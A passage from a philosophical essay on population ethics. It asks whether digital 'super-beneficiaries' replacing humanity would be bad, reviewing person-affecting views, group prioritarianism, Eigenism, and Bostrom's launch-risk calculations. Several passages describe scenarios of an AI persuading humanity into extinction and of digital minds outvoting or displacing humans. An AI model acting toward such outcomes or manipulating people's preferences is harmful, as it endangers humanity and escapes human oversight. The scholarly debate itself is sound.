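Every swap raises all three scores. Giving priority to the worse off does not count against replacing the humans, because each human is replaced by ten beings who each add more value than the human did. Hong notes that the swaps would still be improvements even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, since ten lives at that level are better than one.

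Hong shows that many person-affecting views do not block the chain. On what he calls weak views, effects on particular people are only one of the things that make a world better or worse, so a world can be better overall without being better for anyone. These views can therefore explain why we should conserve resources for future people whose identities depend on our choice, but they can also approve each swap.

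On strong person-affecting views, one world is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. Hong assumes that a person with a good life would not be better off, worse off or equally well off in a world where they never exist. A swap is therefore better for no one, so it does not improve the world, and the chain stops at the first step.

But the world after the swap cannot be exactly as good as the world before it either. Hong imagines a third world that is the same as the world after the swap, except that Super Siri, one of the new digital minds, is 100 times happier. This third world is better than the world after the swap. If the worlds before and after the swap were equally good, the third world would have to be better than the world before the swap too. The strong view rules that out, because the third world is not better for anybody than the world before the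 swap. Hong concludes that the strong view has to treat worlds with different populations as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

The strong view has a serious drawback. In Hong's version of the conservation problem, using up resources raises the welfare of people now living from 100 to 110, but later people then have lives at 50. Conserving the resources would instead lead to different later people, with lives at 100. The strong view does not imply that using up the resources is worse.

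### When the replaced person is alive

Hong concludes that even strong person-affecting views give us no reason to think the world would be worse if digital minds replaced humanity. He is right about his own chain, because it compares possible future populations, and a human who is removed at one step never exists in the next population.

Killing is different because the victim exists whether or not the killing happens. Suppose Alice has 40 units of well-being ahead of her, and someone kills her and uses her resources to create Bob, a digital mind. Alice is 40 units worse off than if she had lived. On the strong view, one world can be worse than another when it is worse for someone, so killing her may make things worse. On the narrow view, killing her does make things worse.

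Hong discusses a similar case in a footnote, using a more extreme view on which worlds with different people are always incomparable. On that view, killing Alice to produce Bob can be worse than letting both live, because the same two people exist either way. But it is incomparable with leaving Alice alone and never creating Bob, so a killer could avoid making the world worse just by creating someone. We can accept the Super Siri argument without accepting this, because in that argument nobody who exists in both worlds loses anything. We can treat worlds as incomparable when they differ only in who is created, and still say that a world is worse when a living person has lost her life.

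Hong's claim is therefore true of humans who are never conceived, but false of people whom someone kills or deprives.

Protecting living people becomes harder when there are more than two options. *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares three futures:

- **Humans only:** the 8 billion people alive now and a trillion future humans each have a life worth 1,000.
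- **Servants:** the same humans each have 2,000, and 10 trillion artificial minds serve them, with lives worth 1 each.
- **Replacement:** someone kills the 8 billion early, leaving them 10 each, and 11 trillion artificial minds have lives worth 10,000 each.

The total and average views imply that we should choose replacement, and so do several person-affecting views, including one on which we should minimise how far people fall short of the best lives they could have had. Presentism and the narrow view imply that we should instead choose the future with the servants, since it is best for the 8 billion living humans. But that future also contains 10 trillion minds whose lives are barely worth living.

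The post's author tentatively prefers a view adapted from the economist Partha Dasgupta. The first step is to discard any future that is worse than another with the same number of people. This rules out the future with servants, because the replacement future has equally many people and they are much better off. The second step is to choose the remaining future that is best for those who will exist anyway, which is the humans-only future. This seems the right answer, but it depends on the servant and replacement futures having exactly the same number of people. If the replacement future had just one more mind, the view would again favor the future with servants.

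### Giving priority to groups

Hong wants a theory on which losing humanity would be worse, not just incomparable. He starts from a choice between building a mall that gives 1,000 humans 1 unit each per year and saving a habitat where 100 polar bears have 5 units each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would still save the last polar bears. Hong's explanation, which he calls group prioritarianism, is that well-being counts for less the more of it a group already has.

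Suppose humans receive *x*% of all resources, digital minds receive *y*%, and digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient. If the value of the world is the sum of the square roots of each group's well-being, it equals √(1000*y*) + √*x*. This is highest when *y* is 1,000 times *x*, so humans should get about 0.1%. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans should get about 0.01%, the share Shulman and Bostrom suggested.

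If we use a logarithm instead of a square root, the value is log(1000*y*) + log *x*, which equals log 1000 + log *y* + log *x*. The digital minds' greater efficiency only adds the constant log 1000, which is the same however resources are divided, so an equal split is best. Humans get about 500 times as much with the logarithm as with the square root, but the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

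With the square root, the theory also gives little weight to human survival. The best division scores about 316.39, while giving everything to digital minds scores about 316.23, so losing humanity would lower the score by only about one part in two thousand.

Unlike the narrow view, Hong's theory can give us a reason to have human children, because the human group would lose well-being without them. But it does not protect any particular human. If someone killed Alice and created an equally happy human in her place, the group's total well-being would be unchanged. Individuals are again replaceable, as with Singer's receptacles, except that the well-being now belongs to humanity as a whole.

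The main objection is that the theory's verdict depends on what counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and digital minds form one group, it becomes something like the total view. Either way, it would support the chain of swaps. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those that help explain large differences in well-being, but he also says we must rely on our judgments about fair distribution to identify them. Someone who sees no reason to favour humans over digital minds could therefore reject his grouping, and nothing in the theory would show that they were wrong.

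Hong also holds that worlds with different groups are incomparable, so we have no reason to create digital minds. He accepts the implication that a world where digital minds have replaced humanity is worse than one where the two share resources, but not worse than one where nobody built digital minds. His theory therefore has the same gap as the extreme view in Alice's case.

### Discounting duplicates

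Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to stop large numbers of newcomers from outweighing an existing community. Eigenism multiplies each being's well-being by its connectedness, which is how much of the community's pattern of memories, values and relationships it carries. When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they divide the credit for it. Newcomers who share only generic things with us, such as language and common knowledge, therefore split a fixed amount of credit, however many of them there are.

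Eigenism could favour replacing humans with super-beneficiaries, although AI Frontiers recommends it as a theory that does not favour replacement. Hendrycks's calculation covers newcomers whose lives are barely worth living, but super-beneficiaries would have excellent lives. Suppose each human has 1 unit of well-being and a tenth of our pattern is generic. The human community then scores 1, and a vast population of newcomers with 0.01 units each could contribute at most 0.001. Digital minds with 100 units each that shared only that generic tenth would score 10. Eigenism would then favour replacing us with them as long as they shared more than 1% of our pattern.

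Hendrycks expects alien or generic AIs to share almost none of our history, projects or relationships. But minds trained on human writing might share much of our language and knowledge. If they do, the limit on numbers would not be enough to protect us from being replaced by minds with much better lives.

### Would it be wrong to have human children too?

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, accepts that we may have some obligation to create super-beneficiaries but thinks a stronger obligation not to create them overrides it. She draws on antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, but not on the asymmetry, which counts only against creating miserable lives and so would not rule out happy super-beneficiaries. She models her case on the argument that people should have fewer children because climate change threatens human survival. She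 argues that building and running ever more digital minds would use up rare metals and damage the climate, endangering both humans and the digital minds.

Conklin recognises that this reasoning also applies to human children, and says that humanity may have to stop reproducing, perhaps temporarily, to survive. But she thinks a small enough human population could live on renewable resources, whereas digital minds would eventually run out of metals because people recycle so inefficiently. Better recycling technology would therefore weaken her case for treating the two differently. Even if recycling never improved, a limited number of digital minds might have very good lives before the metals ran out, and humans might be able to support them without endangering anyone.

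## What the two arguments leave open: gradual replacement, AI minds that already exist, and gambles with everyone's life

Neither argument gives much protection against the kind of replacement Shiller proposed, in which people have fewer and fewer children and nobody dies early. If a couple can either raise one human child or use the same resources to run ten digital minds, the narrow person-affecting view favours neither option. Singer's argument does not apply, because an unconceived child has no desires about the future to thwart.

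Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, so humanity dies out over 120 years. People who hold equivalence views object only to the harm done in dying out, so they would presumably accept this if the AI used good arguments and coerced nobody. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permitted extinction if the extinction did no involuntary harm to the interests of living people.

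Even a voluntary extinction might be miserable for the last people. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, thinks that knowing humanity was about to end could cause a despair that ordinary disasters do not. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler expects that many people would lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value. David Benatar, who thinks having children is wrong, allows that creating some new people might be justified to make the last generations less miserable. But these are reasons to manage the decline carefully, and they would be weaker if the last humans were glad to have digital successors.

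### What would be lost if humanity ended

Further-loss views hold that the absence of humanity is bad in itself, but many of the losses they cite would not occur if digital minds took over. Torres lists several, including unfinished scientific projects, works of art, the memory of the dead, and perhaps the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. Digital minds might finish the science, preserve the art, remember the dead and behave better than we do. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, so replacement by such descendants would not be human extinction in their sense.

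Scheffler's argument is harder to answer by pointing to capable successors. He thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, and that our friendships, songs and family celebrations would end with humanity. Digital minds might have friendships and celebrations of their own, but someone who loves a particular tradition does not want just any good tradition to replace it. People attached to human life therefore have a reason to want it to continue, but the argument does not show that a world without humans would be worse from everyone's point of view. A small surviving human community might also be enough to keep many of the traditions going.

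The narrow view can also count these attachments, because the people who have them are alive. Many people want children or grandchildren, or want humanity to continue. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, the end of humanity could make these people worse off even if it happened after they died. In an interview recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen explains that this theory can count things a person never experiences. For example, if he doesn't want people to say horrible things about him behind his back, then on this theory his life goes better when they don't.

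On the narrow view, even a weak preference could settle the couple's choice. If having a human child would be worth 5 units to them, those 5 units count, but the digital minds' 400 do not. If the couple would rather have digital children, the same view favours creating the digital minds. If everyone stopped caring whether humans existed in the future, perhaps because machines had persuaded them not to, this reason for continuing humanity would disappear.

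Mogensen suspects that human extinction would still be very bad, but he is less certain because of the harm humans do to animals and because of arguments that give special weight to suffering. He thinks these considerations could at most justify voluntary extinction. On one view he discusses, some suffering is so terrible that adding a single life containing it makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives are added with it. This view seems to imply that it would be better if all sentient life ended, since lives with such suffering will probably occur sooner or later. One can avoid that conclusion by supposing that only suffering far worse than anyone will ever endure is bad enough to have this effect.

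That supposition would be less safe for digital minds. Mogensen points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that AIs might have a much greater capacity than humans for both ill-being and well-being. If one digital mind in a billion suffered more than any human can, this view would count against creating the whole population, even if all the others were blissful.

### When digital minds already exist

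Once digital minds exist, both arguments protect them too. Suppose the ten in the resource example are already running and need the same resources as the living person to continue. Their 400 units then count as well as her 40, so the narrow view gives the same answer as the total view. Shulman and Bostrom say that the complications of person-affecting principles "drop away" at this point. A simple utilitarian would then transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

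A digital mind aware of itself as existing over time would also be a person in Singer's sense, so on his debit view a newer version would not make up for deleting it. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make such deletions common, because a company could immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. Many digital minds might then die young although they could have lived for a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom think this could give them an especially strong claim to life-extending resources.

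But Singer's argument would not protect every digital mind. One designed to have no desires about its own future would be replaceable on his account, no matter how intelligent it was. It may also be unclear what counts as one mind. As Mogensen explains to 80,000 Hours, different running copies of a language model may handle different parts of a single conversation while also serving other users. Shutting down one copy might kill someone if each copy were a person, but might kill nobody if the person were the model as a whole.

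*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests saving copies of early AIs so that they can benefit later. Developers could then shut down a dangerous system without permanently ending its prospects. This would be more like putting someone to sleep than killing them, provided the restored mind was the same person.

Existing digital minds could also gain a great deal without anyone creating new ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that running a digital mind on faster hardware benefits that same mind. Suppose a human and an existing digital mind would each have 40 subjective years over the next 40 calendar years, and each subjective year is worth 1 unit. If the resources that would keep the human alive were instead used to run the digital mind ten times as fast, it would have 400 subjective years. It would gain 360 units, and the human would lose 40.

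On the narrow view, all 360 units count, because they go to someone who already exists. A hard person-affecting view gives no reason to favor the human either, since nobody is creating extra lives. Speeding up a mind becomes more expensive as hardware approaches its physical limits, but at lower speeds Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains to be roughly proportional to the cost.

The human might still have a right to her resources. Many non-utilitarian theories forbid taking one person's possessions to benefit another, but that rule gives less guidance on sharing public money. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, which could fall below what a human needs to survive if rapidly multiplying digital minds received equal payments. If the government instead tried to benefit everyone equally, it would give a digital mind another year of life before it gave a human another day.

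Humans could not demand a larger share just because they are biological. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They allow that equal status does not always require equal treatment, since parents may have special duties to their own children. But an AI that had worked beside someone for years might have a better claim to that person's loyalty than a human stranger would.

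Sharing values with digital minds would not be enough to keep humans safe either. Some digital minds might want to own themselves, earn wages and vote, and people who saw them as persons might agree. Digital minds could then outnumber human voters and outcompete human workers. Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, societies will have to change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of minds.

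If a group of humans each needed a trillion dollars to live well, society would support them up to a point but might also hope they had fewer children. Digital minds with exactly our values could come to see us the same way. They might still keep us out of gratitude or respect for our property, or because doing so would take almost none of their resources. If they accepted the narrow view and Singer's argument, they would have reason not to kill living humans, but no direct reason to want more humans.

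### Gambling on longer lives

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing or might kill everyone. On the narrow view, the cure matters a great deal because it would benefit people who are already alive, but it doesn't matter that later generations would never be born if everyone died. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) calculates how much risk would be worth taking if only existing people's interests counted.

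His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 more years to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, people could expect 140 more years on average instead of 40.

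The result depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also considers models that give less weight to years in the distant future. With a discount of 3% a year, the original two life expectancies are worth about 18 and 33 years, and the limit falls to about 44%.

People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Bostrom's formula, without discounting, then gives these results for people alive today:

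| Delay before launch | Risk of universal death at launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 years |
| 9 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 22 years | 16% | 694 years |
| 50 years | 4% | 414 years |

The best delay is about nine years, although the launch would even then have nearly a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Waiting 50 years would make the launch much safer, but most people alive today would die before then. In his more detailed models, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to study.

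Bostrom does not use these calculations to recommend a particular policy. He leaves for later work the impersonal perspective, which also counts possible future generations. He also sets aside digital minds with moral status. If such minds already existed, including them might favour a longer delay, since they would not age and would lose less by waiting. In online discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct or endorse it overall, but thought it might form part of a more plausible view.

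Singer's argument does not rule out the gamble either, because the people who could benefit already exist and want to go on living.

One objection is that the simple model would equally approve of killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. If 3% of people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else died now, the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. Most people would find this appalling. Yet if future generations matter at all, the death of 97% of people seems better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children.

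He replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed, and the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. He added that a lottery in which people killed the losers might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The point about inequality is good, because a failed launch would kill everyone alike. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing for the people who decide to launch, since they would be imposing the risk on everyone else.

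Another objection is that the model ignores what people want for their children. Bostrom replies that grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this reply covers only people alive now, whereas he also cares about future generations.

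Haggstrom's concern could make a large difference even if people put their own lives first. In the example above, people willing to give up about a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations could wait 22 years instead of nine, which would halve the risk of universal death. A person-affecting theory that counts living people's preferences could include this concern without giving any weight to the future generations themselves. When commenters raised people's wish for the world not to end, Bostrom said it belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had set aside.

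Haggstrom also criticises the paper for not discussing consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees, though he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom has said that his analysis can inform the decision regardless of who ought to make it. But a higher average life expectancy does not mean that any particular person has agreed to the risk, and even a majority vote could expose billions of people to a gamble they had refused.
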